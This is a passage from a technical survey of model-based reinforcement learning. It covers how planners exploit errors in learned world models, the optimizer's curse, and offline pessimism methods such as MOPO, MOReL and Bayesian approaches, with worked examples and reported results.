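The first step is Jensen's inequality, the second replaces the largest term by the sum of all terms, and the third is the definition of sub-Gaussian. Taking logarithms and setting $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log N}/\sigma$ gives

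$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \epsilon_i\big] \le \sigma\sqrt{2\log N}.$$

If all plans are equally good, the planner picks the one with the largest error. The table shows what happens when every plan really returns 0.5 and the errors are independent and normal with $\sigma = 0.1$:

| Plans compared | Average predicted return of the chosen plan | Upper limit from the formula | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|
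| 10 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.5 |

Here the chosen plan returns less than the model predicted, but no other plan would have done better. Suppose instead that one plan really returns 0.7 and the rest still return 0.5. With nine other plans to choose from, the planner picks the good one about 67% of the time. With 999 others, it does so only 12% of the time, although the model is no less accurate. Searching more plans helps only if enough of the added plans are really better.

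Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, a name James Smith and Robert Winkler gave it in 2006. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to planning with world models and shows that, on average, the chosen plan falls short of the best candidate by at most $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. The proof assumes that the errors are independent of the plans' true quality and that the planner fixes its candidates without regard to the errors.

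Real planners violate both assumptions, so Jia and colleagues treat the result as a prediction to test. The cross-entropy method, a common planner, samples a batch of action sequences, keeps the few with the best predictions and samples the next batch around them, so the errors in one batch influence which plans it considers next. Models also tend to make larger errors away from their data, and plans with a larger $\sigma$ have a better chance of getting the highest prediction by luck. If the errors there average zero, the planner chooses unfamiliar plans more often than their true returns justify. If the model is pessimistic there, for example after training on mostly low rewards, the planner may hardly ever choose them.

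### Longer plans and bootstrapped values

Longer plans leave more room for selection. If each step adds an independent error of scale $\sigma$, the error of a plan with $H$ steps has scale $\sigma\sqrt H$. But with $k$ actions to choose from at each step there are also $k^H$ possible plans, so $\log N = H\log k$ and the upper limit becomes

$$\sigma\sqrt{H}\,\sqrt{2H\log k} = \sigma H\sqrt{2\log k}.$$

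With four actions and $\sigma = 0.05$, this limit is 0.42 for five steps and 1.67 for twenty. Without selection, the scale of the error would only double, from 0.11 to 0.22. In practice, $\sigma$ tends to grow during a long rollout, because each wrong prediction is the starting point for the next one and the simulated states move away from the data.

Many agents keep their rollouts short and add a learned estimate of the value of the last state. Such an estimate is usually bootstrapped, meaning that the agent trains it partly on its own estimates for later states. This can introduce a similar bias. Let $e(s,a)$ be the error in the estimated value of an action, and let $g(s,a) \ge 0$ be how far the action really falls short of the best one. If the agent values a state by its highest-rated action, the error in the state's value is

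$$\max_a \hat Q(s,a) - V^*(s) = \max_a\big[e(s,a) - g(s,a)\big].$$

An agent overrates a state if it overrates any action there by more than the gap between that action's true value and the best action's. It underrates the state only if it underrates the best action and doesn't overrate any other action enough to close that action's gap.

If a state has two equally good actions, each independently overrated or underrated by 1 with equal probability, at least one is overrated three times in four. Taking the maximum therefore overestimates the state's value by 0.5 on average. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this adds an average error of +0.45 to the estimated value of an action that leads there, and the agent then takes the maximum again one step earlier.

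*Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) derives this formula for Q-learning, a method that learns action values directly from experience, and bounds positive and negative errors separately. The bound on positive errors can shrink more slowly than the bound on negative errors. These are only upper bounds, so the actual errors need not follow the same pattern, though Lee constructs examples in which they do. The analysis involves no dynamics model. Q-learning's samples come from the real environment, where further experience gradually corrects overestimates. An agent that trains its values on simulated transitions lacks this correction wherever the model is optimistic.

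### An early demonstration in a video game

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the best-known early demonstration of a policy exploiting optimistic errors in *World Models* (2018). Their agent played a level of the shooter game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs from the far side of a room. The agent must dodge the fireballs, and its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100.

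Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played at random and trained a recurrent network on them to predict a distribution over the next compressed image. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this network's simulation of the game. In some runs, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the simulated monsters from ever shooting. If a fireball began to form, the controller could also move to make it disappear. These movements didn't have the same effects in the real game.

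The remedy was a temperature setting that controls how random the simulator's predictions are. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and then tested them in the real game:

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
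| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers nearly reached the maximum score in the simulator but did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which scored 210. At these temperatures, the simulator was almost deterministic and its monsters hardly ever shot. At 1.15, the prediction was pessimistic, and the controller was the best of the five. At 1.30, the simulator was so hard that the controller learned less.

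Extra randomness makes it harder for a policy to exploit a particular flaw in the simulator, because the same actions no longer produce the same result every time. But the right temperature, which sets the amount of randomness, depends on the game, and Ha and Schmidhuber could only identify it by testing in the real game.

### Overrated policies and reversed rankings

The simulator overrated the Doom controllers, but an overestimate does no harm if the model overrates every alternative equally.

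*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation by ranking instead. Two transition models are exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_M(\pi) > J_M(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat M}(\pi') > J_{\hat M}(\pi).$$

The definition of exploitation does not require an optimistic error, so both order reversals in the three-action example count. The model that overrated $c$ reversed the order of $a$ and $c$, and the pessimistic error on $b$ reversed the order of $a$ and $b$.

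The main theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions. It requires a set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning that the set includes some policy and every policy reached by a sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. If two models do not rank all policies in the set identically, and neither gives them all the same return, the models rank at least one pair in opposite orders.

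The proof is based on how the two returns change with the policy. If a small change to the policy raises the return in one model and lowers it in the other, the two models rank the old and new policies in opposite orders. If no such reversal occurs in a small region of policies, both returns must increase in the same directions throughout that region. Because the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, this agreement extends to all policies, and the two rankings are identical.

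The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If two rankings are not identical, either they reverse some pair or one has a tie where the other has a strict preference. The theorem rules out models whose rankings differ only in ties. It does not establish how many pairs are reversed or how much a reversal hurts performance.

A corollary extends the theorem to policies whose returns are within any chosen distance of the best, so limiting the agent to good policies does not prevent reversals. But if all the policies have returns within 0.01 of the best, a reversal lowers the real return by at most 0.01. The theorem does not cover a finite list of policies. If their real returns all differ, a model ranks them correctly as long as each predicted return is off by less than half the smallest difference between any two real returns.

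To separate small reversals from large ones, the paper calls two models $\varepsilon$-exploitable if they disagree about a pair of policies by more than $\varepsilon$ in both directions. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states after any action, and let $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$ be the effective planning horizon. With rewards between 0 and 1, the two models are not $\varepsilon$-exploitable if

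$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}.$$

The right-hand side is Lobel and Parr's tight version of the simulation lemma. It limits reversals as follows:

| Largest error $\delta$ | Limit at $\gamma = 0.9$ (highest possible return 10) | Limit at $\gamma = 0.99$ (highest possible return 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.83 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 90.8 |

A model that misplaces at most 1% of the probability can thus make the worse of two policies look better when their true returns differ by up to about 8% of the highest possible return at the shorter horizon, and by up to almost half of it at the longer one.

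The paper reaches the limit with a two-action version of Lobel and Parr's worst case. One action keeps the agent in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other has a probability $\delta$ of moving it permanently to a state with no reward. The model swaps the effects of the two actions. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, always taking the safe action returns 10 and always taking the risky one returns 9.17, but the model predicts 9.17 for the safe action and 10 for the risky one. Even a model that is highly accurate at each step can therefore lead the agent to choose the worse action and lose return over a long horizon, if the same small error recurs at every step.

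### Small errors and close comparisons

The closer two actions are in value, the smaller the error needed to reverse the choice between them. In *Dual-Frontier*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that an arbitrarily small error in the transition probabilities can reverse the ranking of two actions. They also show that a model can be as wrong as possible about the next state and still predict the right return for every policy, if the wrong state has the same value as the right one.

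With the dock on the right, crossing the polished strip is worth 0.646 and the detour 0.656, so the robot should take the detour. If the model's estimate of the chance of getting across is 0.83 instead of 0.80, the strip's estimated value rises to 0.658 and the robot takes the strip. This error of three percentage points loses the robot 0.01 in value. In general, if the model's error in each action's value is at most $b$, it can reverse the ranking of two actions only when their real values differ by less than $2b$. A single small error therefore causes only a small loss, but an agent that makes the same mistake at every step can lose up to $2b/(1-\gamma)$.

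Zhu and colleagues conclude that an agent should check each proposed change separately instead of asking whether its model is accurate overall. Their rule compares a candidate policy with a reference policy and accepts the candidate only if

$$S - B - \xi > 0.$$

$S$ is the candidate's estimated lead in the model, $B$ bounds how far the model's comparison can be from the truth, and $\xi$ bounds the error from estimating $S$ with a finite number of simulations. In the example, $S$ is only about 0.002, so the robot would keep taking the detour unless it knew the chance of crossing very precisely.

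If both limits hold, an accepted candidate is actually better than the reference. Rejection means only that the evidence for the candidate is too weak, not that the candidate is worse. Zhu and colleagues extend the guarantee to agents that replan at every step and decide in each state whether to depart from the reference policy.

They offer two ways to find $B$. If the problem has finitely many states, the agent can try every action in every state many times. The same data then cover any number of later comparisons, including ones the agent chooses after seeing the data. The number of tries needed rises steeply with the horizon. With 16 states, four actions and a model that matches the observed frequencies, the formula requires about 1,400 tries of each state-action pair to certify with 95% confidence a lead equal to the highest one-step reward in a four-step task. For a twelve-step task,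 it requires about 171,000.

The other way is to measure the errors in the model's comparisons on past requests and set $B$ so that the error exceeds it on only a share $\alpha$ of new requests. This assumes that the new requests resemble the old ones. It also limits harmful acceptances as a share of all requests, not of the accepted ones. If $\alpha$ is 5% and the agent accepts only 10% of requests, up to half of the accepted ones could be harmful.

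Both methods limit the absolute error, so they reject some candidates unnecessarily. Errors that make the model pessimistic about the candidate or optimistic about the reference make acceptance safer, but they still widen $B$.

In simulated worlds with 16 states and four actions, the rule lowered the share of harmful decisions from 5.1% to 0.3% over 11,520 requests. Zhu and colleagues also tested it on language models that call software tools. A second model, trained to predict the consequences of actions, proposed revisions to these calls. On a benchmark of function calls, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 69% of the time on its own, 23% when it accepted every revision and 78% with the rule. On two other benchmarks, accepting every revision helped slightly and the rule helped far more. These tests used the calibrated form of the rule, so they do not test the exhaustive audit in a realistic setting.

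### Missed plans and misjudged plans

When a plan fails, the planner may have missed a better one, or the model may have mispredicted the outcome of the plan it chose. Zhu and colleagues prove that recordings of the agent's own episodes are not always enough to tell which happened. They construct environments that produce identical recordings, even though the whole loss comes from how the agent chooses in some of them and from its model in others. The environments differ only in what would have happened after actions the agent never took.

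Jia and colleagues get around this by using tasks with a known solution. In most of them, they take a short piece of a recorded demonstration and make its last frame the goal, so the recorded actions are guaranteed to work. The planner looks for the action sequence whose predicted final image is closest to the goal, and the remaining distance is the plan's cost. When the planner fails, Jia and colleagues have the model score the known solution:

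- If the known solution has a lower predicted cost than every candidate, the planner would have chosen it but never tried it. This is a search failure.
- If some candidate has a predicted cost at least as low, the model did not prefer the plan that works. This is a scoring failure.

They tested three world models in four simulated environments. In PushT, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, and in Wall it has to find the door to the other side. Metaworld and RoboCasa involve a robot arm. The counts for the cross-entropy method are:

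| Environment | World model | Failures | Search failures | Scoring failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | DINO-WM | 34 of 96 | 29 (85%) | 5 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | 28 of 96 | 23 (82%) | 5 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 25 of 64 | 19 (76%) | 6 |
| Metaworld | DINO-WM | 67 of 112 | 0 | 67 (100%) |
| Metaworld | JEPA-WM | 85 of 112 | 0 | 85 (100%) |
| RoboCasa | DINO-WM | 15 of 90 | 0 | 15 (100%) |
| RoboCasa | V-JEPA-2-AC | 10 of 90 | 0 | 10 (100%) |

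So most failures in the two simple environments did not come from exploitation. A better search would have reduced them, but a better model would have helped little. The RoboCasa result is weaker evidence than the Metaworld one because a robot that stood still would have solved 69 of the 90 tasks.

On Metaworld, Jia and colleagues ran the plans and compared the predicted cost with the cost of the real final image. Whenever DINO-WM's candidate with the lowest predicted cost failed, its real cost was higher than predicted, typically by a factor of 2.3. Selecting plans by predicted cost should produce this optimistic error. The model was also pessimistic about the known solutions, predicting an average cost of 0.58 when their real cost is zero. It predicted an average of 0.32 for the plans the planner chose, so both errors biased the planner toward the wrong plans.

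The cost function worked well on real final images, where it distinguished successful from failed plans with an AUROC of 0.94. On predicted images, its AUROC was 0.54, close to chance. When a successful plan was paired with a failed plan from the same task, the cost computed from predicted images ranked only 25% of pairs correctly. Selection would explain why this is worse than chance, since many of the failed plans were in the comparison because their predicted cost was low.

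Another test is to give the search four times as many samples. With DINO-WM, the larger search found plans with a lower predicted cost in 108 of 112 Metaworld tasks, but the number of solved tasks went from 45 to 43. On PushT, it raised successes from 62 to 70. JEPA-WM fits this pattern less well, since its successes rose from 27 to 34 on Metaworld, which could be chance, and only from 68 to 70 on PushT.

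The larger search also reached new kinds of plans, so Jia and colleagues separately varied only the number of candidates drawn from a fixed set. Choosing from more candidates raised the success rate from 47% to 63% on the Metaworld tasks where DINO-WM ranked candidates best, but lowered it from 42% to 32% on those where it ranked them worst. They made this comparison after seeing the main results, so it is weaker evidence than the tests they had specified in advance.

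The type of failure depends on the model as well as the task. Jia and colleagues stored DINO-WM's prediction network for PushT at progressively lower numerical precision and left everything else unchanged. The share of scoring failures on a set of development tasks rose from 22% at full precision to 80% at six bits and 100% at three. Moving the goal twice as far away turned half of DINO-WM's PushT failures into scoring failures, as expected if errors build up over longer plans.

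Where the model's evaluations of plans were wrong, ignoring them worked better. Averaging the 30 most similar demonstrations solved 127 of 168 new Metaworld tasks, whereas using the model to choose among those 30 solved at most 87. But the averaging method requires the intended final position of the robot's hand, and it solved only 13 tasks without that information.

A scoring failure does not prove that the planner searched adequately, because it may have missed other good plans that the model would have rated correctly. The label also depends on which known solution is used as the reference, but when Jia and colleagues used other successful plans, almost all labels stayed the same.

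### A planner whose predictions held up

An agent that plans in a learned model does not always exploit the model's errors. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) presents a model predictive control planner that starts from a trained policy, simulates five variations of its actions and improves each one by following the gradient of the predicted return. In an appendix, Spieler and Behnke report small differences between predicted and real returns on Acrobot Swingup, in which the agent has to swing up a two-link pendulum. They tested three training runs for ten episodes each and take the result as a sign that the policy may not be exploiting the model.

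They suggest two reasons. First, the planner looks only a short way ahead, 15 steps in the version built on the Dreamer agent, so errors have little time to build up. Second, the agent carries out only the first action of each plan before replanning. For example, the model may wrongly expect a robot to slide neatly round a corner five steps from now, but the robot observes its real position several times before it gets there, and each new plan starts from that position. An optimistic error late in the plan therefore matters only if it changes the first action.

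The small search probably also helps. The largest of five independent normal errors averages $1.16\sigma$, compared with $3.85\sigma$ for the largest of 10,000. PlaNet, an earlier planner in the same comparison, evaluates 10,000 plans at every step. The gradient step adds some selection for optimistic errors, since it changes the actions in whatever direction raises the prediction, but the planner takes only one such step per plan.

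The measurement covers a single task. The Dreamer version's average return there was only 147 out of a possible 1,000, so the small differences show that the model predicted mediocre returns for mediocre behaviour, but not that its predictions would remain accurate under a stronger optimiser. Spieler and Behnke note that models of other environments may be less accurate. They also found that planning further ahead lowered the performance of another version of the planner on some tasks, possibly because of model errors.

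Replanning does not help if the optimistic error is about the next step. A robot whose model predicts that it can drive through a wall will drive into it, observe that it has not moved, and make the same plan again until it updates the model. A short horizon also makes planning depend more on the value estimate at the end of the plan. TD-MPC2, another agent that Spieler and Behnke build on, simulates only three steps before relying on such an estimate, and they cite research that found TD-MPC2 overestimates values. They therefore added a penalty for disagreement among its value estimates. This penalty was important for performance in training runs with their planner, but adding it to TD-MPC2's own planner after training lowered the average score in all three groups of tasks.

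## Deliberate pessimism when the data are fixed

In offline training, both kinds of error stay in the model. An optimistic error goes unnoticed until the agent uses its final policy. A pessimistic error can only make the agent pass over a good policy for another, and how badly that other policy performs depends on how much the model overrates it. Offline methods therefore deliberately lower the model's predictions where data are sparse.

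### A bound on the loss

Let $\tilde J(\pi)$ be the lowered prediction of a policy's return, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy for which it is highest. For any comparison policy $\pi_c$, adding and subtracting the two lowered predictions gives

$$J_M(\pi_c)-J_M(\hat\pi)=\big[J_M(\pi_c)-\tilde J(\pi_c)\big]+\big[\tilde J(\pi_c)-\tilde J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\tilde J(\hat\pi)-J_M(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest lowered prediction. If $\tilde J$ is a lower bound on the real return of every policy, the last bracket is never positive either. Dropping both leaves

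$$J_M(\pi_c)-J_M(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J_M(\pi_c)-\tilde J(\pi_c).$$

The agent's loss relative to the comparison policy is at most the amount by which it underestimates that policy's value. Underestimating other policies doesn't affect this limit. But the value estimate must be a lower bound for every policy, because nobody knows in advance which one the search will pick.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, derive a more general version. Let $\mu(\pi)$ limit, with high probability, how far the data-based estimate of a policy's return is from the truth. An agent that subtracts a share $\alpha$ of this uncertainty loses at most

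$$\min_\pi\Big\{\big[J_M(\pi^*)-J_M(\pi)\big]+(1+\alpha)\,\mu(\pi)\Big\}+(1-\alpha)\max_\pi\mu(\pi)$$

against the best policy $\pi^*$. The minimum is small if the data describe one good policy well. The maximum is small only if they describe every policy well.

Suppose the data contain many runs of a policy that falls 0.02 short of the best and has an uncertainty of 0.03, while the least familiar policy has an uncertainty of 0.8. The bound is 0.85 without pessimism ($\alpha=0$) and 0.08 with full pessimism ($\alpha=1$). More data from the good policy would hardly improve the bound without pessimism.

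Buckman and colleagues expect agents without pessimism to do about as badly in practice as this worst case. Most tasks have many bad policies and few good ones, and a dataset leaves the values of most policies uncertain, so the most overrated policy is probably a bad one. They also write that the best $\alpha$ generally lies between 0 and 1. Their bound does not support this. No policy's uncertainty exceeds the maximum, so raising $\alpha$ never raises the bound. An intermediate value can make sense for average performance, which a worst-case bound does not describe.

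A simpler kind of pessimism penalises any departure from the policy that collected the data, even when the data cover the alternative. Buckman and colleagues show that this amounts to using a very crude uncertainty estimate. With this penalty, the agent may never find the best policy, even with unlimited data. If a dataset mixes a few expert runs with many random ones, an agent that stays close to the average behaviour in the data acts largely at random, while one that penalises uncertainty can still follow the expert.

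### Covering one good policy

Older guarantees for offline learning require data that cover every policy. In terms of the coverage coefficient, the ratio $d^\pi_M(s,a)/\rho(s,a)$ must be bounded for all policies $\pi$, where $\rho$ is the data distribution. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) requires this only for the comparison policy, which need not be optimal and may even base its actions on the whole history. RAMBO later adapted the paper's pessimistic algorithm, which is an adversarial game.

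If the dataset has enough drives along the detour, the robot can learn to do about as well as a policy that takes it, even if the robot has never seen the far corners of the room. If only one run in fifty took the detour, the ratio along that route is about 50, and the robot needs correspondingly more data.

The result requires the set of candidate models to contain the true dynamics, which nobody can check for a neural network. It also requires the ratio to be reasonably small, but Uehara and Sun note that in continuous spaces it can grow so large that the guarantee is meaningless. They derive tighter measures of coverage for problems with special structure, such as dynamics that are linear in known features. In the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) adds that when the ratio is infinite, consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions, and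 lists offline learning with a model class that lacks the true dynamics as an open problem.

### MOPO's penalty on the reward

To use the one-sided bound, an agent needs predictions that never exceed the real return. Yu and colleagues construct them for MOPO from the version of the signed simulation lemma that pairs the real value function with the model's occupancy. Rearranged, it says

$$J_M(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi_{\hat M}}\big[R(s,a)-\gamma\,\delta_{V^\pi_M}(s,a)\big].$$

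Subtracting $\gamma\delta$ from every simulated reward would thus make the predicted return exactly right. The agent can't compute $\delta$, but it can use a limit on its size. Let $u(s,a)$ be at least as large as the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and real next-state probabilities, and let $c$ be the largest possible size of the value function. Then $|\delta|\le c\,u$, and the agent trains on the penalised reward

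$$\tilde R(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),\qquad \lambda=\gamma c.$$

At every step, the penalty is at least as large as the exact correction, so the penalised return is a lower bound for every policy. Substituting it into the one-sided bound limits the loss against $\pi_c$ to

$$\frac{2\lambda}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi_c}_{\hat M}}\big[u(s,a)\big].$$

The factor of 2 accounts for the case where the model's prediction is already too low by the full amount of the penalty, and the penalty then lowers it by that much again.

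On the polished strip, the model whose training data contain no slides has $u=0.4$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards of up to 1 per step, $c$ is 10 and the penalty is 3.6, although no policy in the room returns more than 1. Even an agent that knew this and set $c=1$ would subtract 0.36, while the exact correction is 0.08. The penalty that the theory requires would make the robot avoid almost anything uncertain, so practitioners tune $\lambda$ instead.

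The penalty also does not depend on the sign of the error. A penalty of exactly 0.08 would correct the prediction when the dock is on the right but double the underestimate when the dock is on the left.

The argument depends on $u$ exceeding the model's error at every state and action. Yu and colleagues assume an oracle that guarantees this, but in practice they use a heuristic based on the variance that the networks predict. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), the original work tried only the largest noise estimate in the ensemble. That estimate measures randomness rather than lack of data, so it still penalizes the agent on the strip even when the model predicts the chance of a slide almost exactly. On a carpet the robot has never touched, the penalty may be too small.

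Later versions often use disagreement between networks instead. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses this disagreement to penalise epistemic uncertainty and trains policies for real robots with proximal policy optimization. Disagreement is closer to what the theory requires, but it misses errors that the networks share, so it does not guarantee a lower bound either.

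### MOReL's absorbing state

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2020), developed at the same time, uses a stricter construction. A detector classifies a state-action pair as known only if the agent can guarantee that the predicted next-state distribution is within $\alpha$ of the real one in total variation, which is half the sum of absolute differences between their probabilities. On known pairs, the agent uses the learned model unchanged. Every unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a large negative reward at every step.

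Suppose that the agent knows the distribution of starting states and that rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. The return in this pessimistic model then exceeds the real return by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha,$$

so it is an approximate lower bound. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.01$, the possible excess is 1.8 times $R_{\max}$, against a highest possible return of 10 times $R_{\max}$.

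If the model is exact on known pairs and the planner finds the best policy in it, the loss against the best real policy is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big],$$

where $T$ is the step at which that policy first takes an unknown action. If this happens at step 20, the limit is 2.4 times $R_{\max}$. At step 5 it is 11.8 times, which is more than the highest possible return. A good policy that leaves the data early therefore gets little protection from the guarantee.

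Part of this loss is unavoidable. Kidambi and colleagues construct problems in which every offline algorithm loses return in proportion to the time the best policy spends outside the data. If $\gamma=0.99$ and the best policy spends 0.1% of its discounted time outside the data, the unavoidable loss is about $0.5R_{\max}$, while MOReL's guarantee allows a loss of up to $20R_{\max}$. The two bounds agree up to a logarithmic factor as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but their constants differ widely.

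In practice, the detector trains four networks and takes the largest distance between any two of their mean predictions. It marks a state-action pair as unknown if this distance exceeds a threshold. The theory assumes a known limit on the model's error, but the threshold limits only the disagreement between networks. If the networks agree on a wrong prediction, the agent treats the pair as known and can exploit the error. If they disagree about a detail that does not affect the return, the agent loses a usable action.

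Whether HALT is pessimistic also depends on its reward. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same construction with a reward of zero at the end state. This is pessimistic as long as ordinary rewards are never negative. If the robot received a reward of −1 for every second it took, an end state with zero reward would be the highest-value state in the model, and the robot would seek out unknown actions to reach it.

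Kidambi and colleagues tested MOReL on four simulated locomotion tasks. Without the absorbing state, the same planner learned well at first and matched some earlier offline methods, but on three tasks its real return fell after a few hundred policy updates. With the absorbing state, learning was stable, and the return in the pessimistic model never rose much above the real return. Yu and colleagues likewise found that MBPO without a penalty did surprisingly well offline. The risk of exploitation therefore grows as the policy is optimised harder.

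The data's coverage also mattered. With the same amount of data, MOReL's policy on the one-legged hopper achieved a return of 3,642 when the data came from a partly trained policy and 2,354 when they came from a random one. On half-cheetah, the returns were 6,028 and 2,698, respectively.

A hard threshold and a soft penalty suit different tasks. MOReL ends the simulated run at the first risky step, whereas MOPO lowers the reward for risky steps but lets the policy take a few and then return to familiar states. On twelve D4RL locomotion datasets, MOReL averaged 64.4 and MOPO 36.6, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is an expert. MOPO scored higher than MOReL on all four half-cheetah datasets, but only 23.7 on a hopper dataset that includes expert runs. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) list MOPO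 at 81.6 for the same kind of dataset. The higher score may come from better tuning or a newer version of the data, so the early comparison may understate how well a reward penalty can work.

### Stopping where the model becomes uncertain

An agent can also limit exploitation by not using the model in uncertain regions at all. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, define a certain area

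$$\mathcal E=\{(s,a): u(s,a)<\kappa_1\}$$

and stop a simulated run as soon as it leaves this area. A second threshold, $\kappa_2$, limits the uncertainty that a run accumulates, because many small errors can add up even inside $\mathcal E$.

Frauenknecht and colleagues also change how the ensemble predicts. Usually the agent picks a network at random for each simulated step, which adds the disagreement between networks to the randomness of the environment. They instead treat the networks' predictions as noisy measurements of one true distribution and combine them into a single estimate, which keeps simulated runs realistic for longer.

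This assumes that the networks are flexible enough for their disagreement to indicate error, and that the ensemble is right on average in the region counted as certain. If regularised networks all miss the same feature of the data, such as the steep curve in the earlier example, they agree, so the region counts as certain and combining their predictions keeps the shared error.

Frauenknecht and colleagues work mainly with agents that learn online. Using their method, a self-balancing unicycle robot learned to race better than a conventional controller after 11 minutes of driving. Because the robot kept collecting data, the region where its model had low uncertainty grew, and experience could correct the remaining optimistic errors. An offline agent gets neither benefit because it can't collect new data.

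Stopping a simulated run early doesn't by itself make the prediction pessimistic, because the agent still needs a value for everything after the last simulated step. MOReL assumes the worst, but many agents use their own value estimate, which can be too high. A stricter threshold for stopping then replaces more of the model's predictions with that estimate, and the total predicted return can become more optimistic.

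### The three actions with a penalty

In the three-action example, Model 2 led the agent to choose $c$, the worst action. Since the data contain neither $b$ nor $c$, suppose that both get a penalty of 4:

| Action | True return | Model 2 | With the penalty | Prediction minus truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 5 | 6 | 6 | +1 |
| $b$ | 8 | 3 | −1 | −9 |
| $c$ | 2 | 9 | 5 | +3 |

The agent now picks $a$ and earns 5. It avoids $c$, which would have returned 2, but also misses $b$, which would have returned 8. Any penalty above 3 has the same effect.

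The guarantee does not apply here, because the predictions for $a$ and $c$ are still too high. To make them lower bounds on the true returns, the penalty would have to be at least 1 on $a$ and 7 on $c$. With exactly those penalties, the prediction for $a$ equals its true return, so the one-sided bound guarantees that the agent loses nothing relative to choosing $a$. The bound is weak relative to $b$, because the agent is very pessimistic about $b$.

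The penalty has the wrong sign for $b$. The model already underrated $b$ by 5, and the penalty raises the underestimate to 9. Even if the model had correctly rated $b$ at 8, the penalty would lower that to 4 and the agent would still pick $a$.

### Optimistic simulation with penalised rewards

An agent trained on penalised rewards also tends to avoid unfamiliar actions in its simulated runs, so it may miss actions that would be worth taking even after the penalty. Zhai, Li and colleagues addressed this with a method called ORPO in *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024). They trained one policy on $R+\lambda u$, so that it sought out uncertain actions in the model, and then relabelled its simulated transitions with a penalised reward. A second policy learned from the relabelled transitions, its own simulated runs and the real data. Only this second policy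 was meant for the real environment.

In a toy task, the agent started in a diagonal band across a square and earned more reward towards the upper right. The data covered only the band. ORPO's policy reached the high-reward region, but MOPO's did not.

Zhai and colleagues report an average improvement of 30% over penalty-based baselines on D4RL, but the results varied widely. Their method scored 40.8 to MOPO's 20.7 on half-cheetah with random data, and 55.5 to 16.8 on one walker dataset. On hopper with random data, it scored 9.2 to MOPO's 31.7.

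ORPO helps the agent optimise inside the pessimistic model but does not make that model less pessimistic. In the three-action example, simulating $b$ more often would change nothing, because its penalised return would still be −1.

### Averaging over plausible models

A more fundamental objection is that planning for the worst plausible model gives up too much in all the others. A Bayesian agent weights the models by how probable they are given the data and maximises the average return:

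$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat M\sim P(\cdot\mid\mathcal D)}\big[J_{\hat M}(\pi)\big].$$

Its policy can depend on everything it has observed since the start of the episode, so it can try an uncertain action, see what happens and adjust without further training.

Uehara and Sun had already analysed an algorithm for this setting. It repeatedly draws a model from the posterior distribution and improves the policy by one step in that model. The algorithm needs no penalty, and the data only have to cover one good policy. However, its guarantee holds on average over the prior, not for every environment.

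Ni and colleagues illustrate the Bayesian agent's advantage with two slot-machine arms and episodes of 100 pulls. The data contain pulls of only one arm, which pays out half the time. Their ensemble was about ten times as uncertain about the unfamiliar arm as about the familiar one. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the agent always chose the familiar arm. The Bayesian agent tried the other arm briefly, then settled on the better one.

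Suppose the agent spends ten pulls on the unfamiliar arm and then judges correctly. If that arm pays out 20% of the time, the agent loses three payouts on average out of an expected 50. If it pays out 80% of the time, the agent gains 30 on average. The same agent would find $b$ in the three-action example if it could choose many times and one try did little harm, but it can't adjust when it has only one choice.

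Ni and colleagues built an agent called NEUBAY on this principle. It trains 100 dynamics networks and uses a single one throughout each simulated run, so that each run takes place in one plausible world. It applies no penalty and stops a run only when the uncertainty exceeds the highest value in the dataset, which often allows hundreds of steps.

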